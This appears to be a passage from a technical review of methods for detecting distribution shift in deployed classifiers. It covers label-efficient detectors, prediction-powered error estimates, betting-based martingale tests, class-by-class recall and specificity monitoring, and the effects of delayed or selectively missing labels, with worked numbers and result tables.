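Here *b* is the share of items the operator labels while nothing is wrong, and *h* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new error rate and the highest tolerated one. *A* sets how strict the test is, and the probability of a false alarm within the first *m* items is at most *m*/*A*. Suppose the operator tolerates an error rate of 18%, the true rate jumps to 31%, *A* is 1,000 and *b* is 1%. The first term is then about 140 items and the second is 100.

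Requesting labels as soon as the inputs shift can remove the second term, but only if the harmful change also shifts the inputs. It can also use many labels. The 1% budget applies to unchanged data, and in Cao's experiments the input trigger requested almost every label after harmless shifts.

A fixed labelling schedule makes the number of labels predictable. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues developed the detector CDSeer with the telecommunications company Ericsson (*Time to Retrain?*, 2024). CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 items by similarity, and experts label one item from each group, which comes to at most 1% of the stream. CDSeer keeps the 15 most recent labels, spreads them to nearby unlabelled items, and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. A standard change detector then monitors how often the deployed classifier and the inspector disagree.

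The table compares CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels according to the classifier's confidence. Recall is the share of real changes that the detector found.

| Stream | CDSeer: labels | CDSeer: precision / recall | ECHO: labels | ECHO: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | 0.6% | 71% / 100% | 48% | 14% / 100% |
| SEA (artificial) | 0.6% | 62% / 80% | 100% | 50% / 50% |
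| Sine (artificial) | 0.6% | 48% / 80% | 0.03% | 100% / 50% |
| Electricity prices | 0.6% | 30% / 73% | 49% | 11% / 82% |
| Rain | 0.6% | 15% / 80% | 100% | 7% / 100% |
| Failed computing jobs | 0.8% | 18% / 36% | 92% | 1% / 75% |

ECHO requested anywhere from almost none to all of the labels, while CDSeer requested less than 1%. On the router data, CDSeer made 80 requests for about 280 labels in total, while ECHO made 22,459 requests. According to Pham and colleagues, the inputs do not change in the first three streams, only how the class depends on them. Request-and-Reverify could not have detected these changes, but CDSeer found most of them because it requests labels whether or not anything looks unusual.

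These precision and recall figures rest on little data. Each of the first three streams contains only two changes. In the other three, nobody knows when the changes happened, so the researchers treated the alarms of a detector with access to every label as the true changes. On every stream, at least 29% of CDSeer's alarms were false, and each false alarm would need its own check.

### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

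Another way to save labels is to let a model make most of them. Its labels will contain errors, but a small sample with true labels can measure the effect of those errors and remove it. Zhang and colleagues call their version prediction-powered risk monitoring. It estimates the classifier's current error rate as

estimate = η × (error against model-made labels, unlabelled items) + (true error, labelled items) − η × (error against model-made labels, labelled items)

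The weight η controls how far the estimate relies on the model-made labels. At η = 0 the estimate uses only the true labels.

Suppose a second model labels 10,000 items, and the deployed classifier gives a different label to 17% of them. People then find the true classes of another 200 items from the same period. The deployed classifier is wrong on 36 of these (18%) and gives a different label from the second model on 32 (16%). With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 17% + 18% − 16% = 19%.

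If the second model disagrees with the classifier on 30 of the 36 true errors, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for the 200 true labels alone. The operator would need about 700 true labels to get the same precision without the second model.

A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The model's mistakes affect both the first and last terms, and on average they cancel as long as the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. The operator therefore has to choose the labelled items at random from the current stream, because the mistakes would no longer cancel if only flagged items were labelled.

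Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas's fully labelled risk test. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, whatever kind of shift occurs and however bad the model-made labels are. The label-free tests offer a weaker guarantee because it depends on an untestable assumption about their proxy. The operator may adjust η over time, using only earlier data. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best value from the previous 60 steps.

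The combined test saved a modest number of true labels in their experiments. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled items. On the increasingly noisy images described earlier, the combined test raised its alarm about 40 steps before the labelled test. This saved about 40 true labels but required running a second classifier on more than 11,000 images. When the deployed classifier's own class probabilities replaced the second model's labels, the combined test raised its alarm at step 760, compared with 790 for the labelled test.

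In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. Its running error passed the limit at step 280. The labelled test raised an alarm at about step 530. The combined test raised one at step 509 with the weakest model as labeller and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the combined test with the weakest labeller raised an alarm at step 528, barely earlier than the labelled test, which uses no model as labeller.

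Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak labeller helps so little because the estimate can lie between −η and 1 + η, while a true error rate lies between 0 and 1, and the confidence bound has to allow for the wider range. Model-made labels speed up detection only if they reduce the noise enough to offset this. In most experiments, the researchers also accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, far more than the usual 5%. A stricter setting would lengthen all the delays.

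The same correction could reduce the number of true labels needed to search for missed cases. Suppose a second model finds 80% of the cases that the deployed classifier leaves unflagged and wrongly marks 0.3% of the other unflagged items. With plenty of unlabelled items and η = 1, telling a 1.2% share of missed cases from a 1.8% share would take about 800 true labels instead of 1,900. This would be hard to achieve, because the second model would have to be good at finding cases that the deployed classifier classifies as ordinary.

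### Betting on predictions

The combined error estimate shows how often the classifier is wrong, but not why. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use a few labels and many unlabelled items to test the prevalence itself, or P(Y|X). At each step, the test fits a small model to a fresh batch of labelled items and predicts the classes of a batch of unlabelled ones. It turns the predictions into a score that grows with the number of predicted cases. It then simulates, for example, 128 pairs of batches as they would look if nothing had changed, and scores each pair in the same way. The evidence from the step is

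e = 129 × (score of the real batch) / (sum of all 129 scores)

If nothing has changed, the real batch is just one of 129 equivalent batches, so the average value of *e* is 1. The product of the values of *e* from successive steps is therefore an e-process, and the test rejects at the 5% level when the product reaches 20. If the real score is 60 in every step and the simulated scores average 50, *e* is about 1.2 each time and the test rejects after 17 steps.

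A rejection shows only that the data no longer come from the old joint distribution. The operator can read it as a change in prevalence only by assuming label shift, or as a change in P(Y|X) only by assuming that the distribution of inputs stayed the same. Tenzer and colleagues state both conditions. If only the false-positive rate had risen in the worked example, a test that assumed label shift would eventually reject, and the operator would wrongly conclude that prevalence had risen, even though labelled items in the stream could have shown otherwise.

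The test also has to simulate the old data accurately. If the simulation is slightly wrong, the limit on false alarms rises by up to the total variation distance between the true and simulated data over all the steps so far, and this distance can grow as monitoring continues.

In simulations with 15 labelled items per step, Tenzer and colleagues tried to detect a rise in prevalence from 50% to 52%. Their test helped most when the input was only weakly related to the class and unlabelled items were few. When the input was strongly related to the class and unlabelled items were plentiful, a simple test on the inputs alone did best. Their test also beat prediction-powered testing on Californian census data, where it tested whether private health insurance had become more common between 2017 and 2019. For the census data, the researchers checked that the class-conditional distributions had stayed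 the same. An operator would need labels from both periods to do this.

### Better accuracy after retraining

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that better accuracy after retraining does not confirm that the alarm was right, although operators often treat it as confirmation. Retraining after a real change should improve accuracy, but accuracy can also improve without a real change. The new model may be better because it has seen more data, or because neighbouring items in a stream are similar, so the recent items it was trained on resemble the next ones to arrive.

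In *Request-and-Reverify*, DDM found none of the changes in the Keystroke stream, yet accuracy with DDM was 67%, compared with 56% for the classifier that was never updated. The extra 11 points must have come from retraining after false alarms. HHT-CU found only 14% of the changes and reached 88% accuracy.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the objection on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 items. They attached four drift detectors to simple classifiers that restarted from scratch after each alarm, and compared them with classifiers that restarted or retrained on a fixed schedule. On the electricity stream, a simple classifier was 76.3% accurate without restarts and 86.3% accurate when it restarted every 60 items. The best detector reached 86.7%. On the forest-cover stream, the most accurate method, at 91.4%, repeated the last true class.

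They also compared two ordinary random forests, retrained on a schedule, with two forests designed for streams, one of which has built-in drift detection. One ordinary forest trained on all past data and the other only on the latest batch. When all four forests had to update on the same schedule, one of the ordinary forests had the highest accuracy on each of the 11 streams. The forest trained on all past data beat the one trained on the latest batch on every stream except the electricity stream and two insect streams, one with an abrupt change and one with a gradual change. On the other eight, discarding the old items should have helped if they had become seriously misleading. But the latest batch was often only 50 items, so the benefit of a larger training set may have outweighed some real change.

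These experiments show that a drift detector is often unnecessary for keeping a classifier accurate. They don't show that the streams were stationary, which is unknown for most of them. The objection also has a limit, because a gain from retraining does imply a change under some conditions, which Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) study in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*. If a training method approaches the best possible model as its data grow, two large samples from the same distribution lead to equally good models. A gain that persists however large both samples are therefore requires a change in the distribution. For sufficiently flexible classifiers that output probabilities, with squared error as the measure, Hinder and colleagues prove that P(Y|X) has changed if and only if no single model does well in both periods. With less flexible models, such as linear regression,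 a change in the inputs alone can prevent any single model from doing well in both.

A fair comparison trains the same method on equally large samples from before and after the alarm, then tests both models on new items from after it. The second test in HHT-CU comes close, since it uses two halves of equal size. But it can still falsely signal a change in a stationary stream if neighbouring items resemble each other, because shuffling removes that resemblance and makes the original order look unusual.

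Correctly detecting a change in P(Y|X) would not identify its cause, because label shift changes P(Y|X) too. In the two-class example, the label shift leaves the error rate at 15.9%, and retraining, which moves the cut to its new best position, lowers it to 11.2%. Moving class 1 to an average of 1.5 raises the error rate by almost half, to 23.4%, but retraining then lowers it only to 22.7%.

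## Separating the causes once all labels arrive

Once the true class of every item is known, the operator can count the classifier's errors instead of inferring them. The count alone doesn't show why the error rate changed, but the operator can now compare each class's recent items with its earlier ones. Label shift does not affect this comparison, which was not possible with predicted classes alone.

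### One detector per true class

Stucchi, Frittoli and Boracchi (2022), in *Class Distribution Monitoring for Concept Drift Detection*, run a separate change detector on each true class. Their method sorts the training items of a class into 16 bins according to their inputs. After deployment, each labelled item updates only the detector of its own class, which keeps a running share of recent items in each bin. A new item counts for 3% of this running share and the older items for the rest. The detector then computes

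sum over the bins of (running share − expected share)² / expected share

and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. An alarm from any one class counts as an alarm for the whole stream, and the method reports which class caused it.

Running several tests side by side does not produce the usual increase in false alarms here, because each item updates exactly one detector. If each detector has a 1 in 375 chance of a first false alarm at every update, the chance per item is also 1 in 375 however many classes there are, and the average time to a false alarm is 375 items.

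The same argument explains why label shift does not trigger the detectors. If class 1 falls from half of the stream to a fifth, its detector updates less often, but each update has the same chance of a false alarm as before. The experiments did not test this, because they changed only the class-conditional distributions. When a class becomes rare, its detector takes longer to detect a change in that class.

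Stucchi and colleagues tested the method on sensor recordings of four species of flying insects, whose wing beats vary with temperature. After 160 items, the temperature changed for one or more species. They compared the method with a detector that tracks a classifier's errors (ECDD) and two that track the inputs of all classes together. All four methods averaged about 375 items between false alarms. The table shows the average detection delay in items.

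| Species that changed | One detector per class | Errors (ECDD) | All inputs (Scan-B) | All inputs (QT-EWMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 180 | 236 | 209 | 252 |
| Two | 132 | 181 | 147 | 194 |
| Three | 108 | 141 | 113 | 154 |
| All four | 91 | 122 | 89 | 128 |

Separate detectors helped most when a single species changed, because the unchanged species no longer diluted the signal. The delays are long compared with the 375 items between false alarms, so an operator using these settings would have to expect many late detections and many false alarms.

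The method reacts to any change within a class, harmful or not. In a second experiment, each of two classes formed a round cloud of points. When one cloud moved at right angles to the line joining the two, the error rate stayed the same and ECDD missed the change, but the detector for that class found it. ECDD detected the change faster only for a small set of movements that raised the error rate a lot without shifting the cloud far.

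### Betting against the hypothesis that nothing changed

Conformal test martingales turn the search for a change into a game. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on how unusual each new labelled item will be. The measure of unusualness is a conformal p-value like those in the malware tests: the rank of the item's score among the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bet on low p-values multiplies the capital by

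1 − (p − 0.5)

so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. These factors average 1 if nothing has changed, and no betting strategy can expect a profit. If the new items are unusual, low p-values become common and the capital grows. With every p-value at 0.1, it would pass 100 after 14 items.

The capital is an e-process, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 in an unchanged stream.

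Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict quality ratings on white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. With a random forest, the capital reached roughly 10⁷⁰. With an alarm set at a capital of 100, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the model's signed error and 29 when it was the distance to the nearest training wine, which doesn't use the ratings. But the distance score also reacts to input changes that leave the predictions just as good.

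The gambler's capital tends to shrink during a long quiet period. If it has fallen to 0.001 when the change comes, it has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use CUSUM, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. The guarantee then covers only the average time between false alarms, as it did for the dengue detector.

### Splitting the bet in two

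A single capital shows that something changed, but not what. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) splits the capital into two factors, one for concept shift and one for label shift. It uses "concept shift" for a change in P(X|Y), such as a new variant of Covid-19 that causes different symptoms. An outbreak of the old variant would be label shift.

One factor is the capital from betting on each item's rank among items of the same true class. Label shift changes how often each class appears but not the ranks within a class, so this capital has no tendency to grow. Vovk proves that this holds for any sequence of labels, even one with strong patterns, such as the letters of an English text, where "u" nearly always follows "q".

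The other factor comes from a bet on the labels. Each item's score is the average for its class, so the ranks depend on which classes arrive and when. The capital from this bet can grow when some classes become more common. Multiplying the two capitals gives a valid test of whether anything changed, and on a logarithmic scale the total evidence is the sum of the two parts. Vovk does not prove that the label bet is unaffected by changes within a class. The bet's false-alarm limit assumes that nothing changed, and its scores depend partly on the inputs.

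Vovk ran the bets on USPS, a set of 9,298 images of handwritten digits, with the 7,291 original training images first and the 2,007 test images after them. He scored each image by dividing its distance to the nearest image of another digit by its distance to the nearest image of the same digit. An ordinary bet, which does not separate the two kinds of change, ended with a capital above 10¹⁸. The within-class bet ended at about 10¹⁰ and started growing only among the test images. The label bet ended even higher than the ordinary one, so label shift alone could account for all the evidence of change from the ordinary bet.

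However, the score affects how the evidence is split between the two bets. When Vovk used only the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the within-class bet did much better and the label bet much worse. Pairing the best version of each gave a capital of about 5 × 10⁴³. The sizes of the two factors therefore do not measure how much each kind of change contributed, and a bet can end with low capital even if the change it was meant to detect occurred. High capital is strong evidence against an unchanged stream, although Vovk chose the betting settings partly because they worked well on this data set.

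Even a clear result from the within-class bet does not identify the real-world cause of the change. Vovk notes that the same digit can start to look different because people write it differently or because someone scans it with different equipment.

### Separating concept shift from covariate shift

An operator deciding whether to retrain may care more about whether the change is in P(X) or P(Y|X). To separate the two, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two bets, one using only the inputs and the other using the deployed model's scores, such as the size of its errors.

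When the bet on inputs passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting the old items to match the new inputs. If patients under 40 have become twice as common, each old patient under 40 counts double when WATCH ranks a new item's score. As long as P(Y|X) is the same and the weights are right, the p-values behave as if nothing had changed and the bet on model scores stays low. A high bet on inputs with a low bet on model scores therefore suggests that the inputs changed but P(Y|X) did not.

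| Bet on inputs | Bet on model scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change found |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift, a change in P(Y given X) |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a sepsis model. A shift towards young adults, whom the training data cover well, is mild. A shift to patients much older than any in the training data is extreme, because there are no similar training examples to reweight. A new microbe that is especially severe in children would be concept shift.

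The third row of the table is ambiguous. A concept shift that also changes the inputs sets off both bets, and WATCH then attributes the change to the inputs. This may have happened in spring 2020, when hospitals had different patients and the meaning of a fever also changed. Label shift normally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so it could also produce this result.

In an experiment on medical spending, the inputs shifted towards people whose costs were easier to predict. An ordinary conformal test martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals had become more reliable, while WATCH adapted and raised none. On three data sets with concept shift, WATCH detected the shift after 116, 190 and 173 items on average. The labelled risk test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803 with the same limit on false alarms. The ordinary martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting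 avoids needless alarms but does not speed up detection. Prinster and colleagues also show that, averaged over 200 runs, the two bets give the right diagnosis for each kind of shift, but it is unclear from these averages how often a single run would be misread.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares a re-implementation of WATCH with a new monitor that measures the two kinds of change from the same data. The monitor trains two models to guess whether an item comes from an old window or a recent one. The first is given only the input, and the second is also given the true class. If P(Y|X) has not changed, knowing the class does not improve the guess once the input is known, so if the second model guesses better, that indicates concept shift. When the inputs in the two windows barely overlap, the monitor flags the windows as not comparable.

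The artificial streams had 20,000 items and changed halfway. WATCH detected strong changes much faster than Oda's monitor, which works on blocks of items and needed between 500 and 1,650 items across all the streams. WATCH needed 34 to 51 items when a new rule for assigning classes replaced the old one, and 55 to 103 on covariate shift. On a weaker concept shift, WATCH missed three changes out of five and found the other two after 821 and 5,506 items. It also raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried. Oda's monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. Oda designed both the monitor and the benchmark, and the WATCH results come from Oda's version of the software.

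A wrong diagnosis can waste labels or miss a large gain in accuracy. After a pure covariate shift, a policy of always retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. After the rule was replaced, retraining raised it from 60.4% to 86.2%.

### Monitoring recall and specificity

The most familiar use of late labels is to track the classifier's error rate, but a change in prevalence can move that rate even when nothing changes within either class. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of cases and correctly labels 70% of non-cases. At a prevalence of 50%, it misclassifies 20% of items. If prevalence falls to 10%, it misclassifies 28%, because most items now belong to the class it handles worse. A detector that monitors the error rate would raise an alarm.

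Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore monitor recall (the true-positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). Each is calculated within one true class, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. The table shows both measures for the earlier example with two normal distributions and a cutoff at 1.

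| What happened | Error rate | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Label shift: class 1 falls to 20% of the stream | 15.9% | 57.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Class 1 moves towards the cut, to an average of 1.5 | 23.4% | 81.3% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| Class 0 moves towards the cut, to an average of 0.5 | 23.4% | 73.2% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| One item in ten changes its true class at random | 22.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

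Recall and specificity do not change under label shift, and they show which class moved in the next two rows. They also fall in the last row, where label-free tests miss the change. But they reveal only changes that move items across the cut. If class 1 moved further from the cut, recall would rise. A change that left the same share of class 1 on each side would not affect recall, but the detectors of Stucchi and colleagues could find it.

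With more than two classes, specificity depends on prevalence. Prati and de Faria classified network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. When two rare kinds of attack became five times as common, the specificity of the "normal" class fell from 95.5% to 88.0%, although the traffic within each class had not changed. The classifier mistakes some kinds of attack for normal traffic more often than others, so specificity changes with the mix of attacks. The remedy is to track, for each true class separately, how often the classifier assigns it to each of the others.

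The averages also have to cover the most recent items of each class, as Prati and de Faria's do, rather than a recent period of time. In one worked example, recall falls from 75% to 50% while the class becomes four times rarer. An average over recent time still gives a recall of 62.5%, because most of the cases it includes are old.

They set every threshold so that 5% of unchanged streams would raise an alarm at some point. On simulated streams with label shift, the test on class-by-class averages raised alarms 0.2 percentage points less often than on unchanged streams, a difference within sampling noise. The same test on time-based averages raised them 6.4 points more often. DDM, which monitors the error rate, raised no extra alarms when the classifier was equally accurate on both classes, but raised them up to 70 points more often when it correctly identified 90% of cases and 70% of non-cases.

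The pattern was the same with real data on electricity prices, flight delays and network traffic. The researchers trained a classifier once and drew random items from each class to get the prevalence they wanted. With class-by-class averages, the alarm rate was one point lower under label shift than without it. With time-based averages, it was 7.2 points higher.

The drawback is weak detection when a class is rare. The test detected a 20-point drop in specificity in 86% of simulated runs, but an equal drop in recall in 53%. The detection rate for recall rose from 19% with about 25 cases after the change to 85% with about 250.

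### Real streams in their original order

Drawing items at random removes any order the real stream had. Prati and de Faria repeated the test with the items of each class in their original order and added no change. The class-by-class test now raised an alarm in 68% to 99% of runs on the electricity and flight data. An operator could not attribute such an alarm to label shift or concept shift, even with every label.

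Part of the excess alarms occur because neighbouring items resemble each other. When the researchers corrected for this, the alarm rate fell from 99% to between 22% and 25% on the electricity data, and from about 75% to about 48% on the flight data. But the correction also made the test miss real damage. When they scrambled the classifier's most important inputs on the electricity data, the test found the change in only 9% to 29% of runs, down from more than 90% without the correction.

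They attribute the rest to real change in P(X|Y), which the experiment could not separate from the effect under test. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore be correct. For example, the electricity stream contains a documented change in market rules. Raising the thresholds until the unmodified streams produced no alarms left the test almost unable to detect the scrambled inputs.

### Late and missing labels

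Late labels delay these tests by at least as long as the labels take to arrive. In Oda's experiments, concept shift took 1,300 items to detect with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 items late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Late labels did not slow the detection of covariate shift, which requires no labels.

Until an item's label arrives, Prati and de Faria estimate its contribution to the counts from the classifier's probabilities. A flagged transaction with a 70% probability of fraud adds 0.7 to the true positives and 0.3 to the false positives. When the label arrives, the software replaces these fractions with a whole count. The error in the estimate is the average difference between the probabilities and the true classes of the pending items, so its accuracy depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated. If they are well calibrated, about 70% of the transactions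 given a 70% probability of fraud are fraudulent.

The researchers therefore keep adjusting the probabilities with the labels that have arrived, but the adjustment lags behind the stream by the length of the label delay. After a concept shift, items awaiting labels still get probabilities that suited the old stream, so the interim estimate can hide the change until their labels arrive. If labels take longer to arrive than the monitoring window lasts, the estimate is based entirely on the classifier's confidence in its own predictions.

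In a simulated credit stream, delay alone caused little error in measured recall. Labels took about 60 steps to arrive for cases and about 5 for non-cases, but recall computed from the arrived labels was off by only 0.3 percentage points on average. This is because recall depends only on cases, which were all similarly late. The interim estimate was less accurate here, and was 5.5 points too high.

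Selectively missing labels do much more harm. Suppose a lender learns the outcome of every loan it grants but investigates only 10% of those the classifier flags. Of 100 true cases, the classifier flags 70 and misses 30. The lender then sees all 30 missed cases but only 7 of the flagged ones, and computes a recall of 7/37, or 19%, instead of the true 70%. Counting each investigated case ten times gives the correct recall, 70/100.

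In the simulation with this kind of gap, recall estimated from the arrived labels was 43 points too low on average. Weighting the investigated items reduced the average error to 3 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 14 points. The interim estimate with calibrated probabilities was 1.3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

Uncalibrated probabilities can greatly inflate an estimated F1 score. In a test on a real stream of 284,807 card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, the labels of most flagged transactions were hidden. The classifier flagged far too many transactions, and its true F1 score was 0.012. Using its raw probabilities in place of the hidden labels gave an estimate of 0.947, because the classifier assigned high fraud probabilities to its false alarms. After recalibration, the estimate was 0.011.

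Even after recalibration, the interim estimate of recall was 14 points too low when labels on the card stream were also late, by about 300 transactions on average. Weighting the investigated items kept the recall estimate within half a point of the truth, with or without delay, in every such test that counted the whole stream equally. This weighting requires the exact probability that each item gets a label, which the researchers knew because they had simulated the investigations. When that probability depended on the true class, weights that ignored this made the recall estimate 23 points too high.
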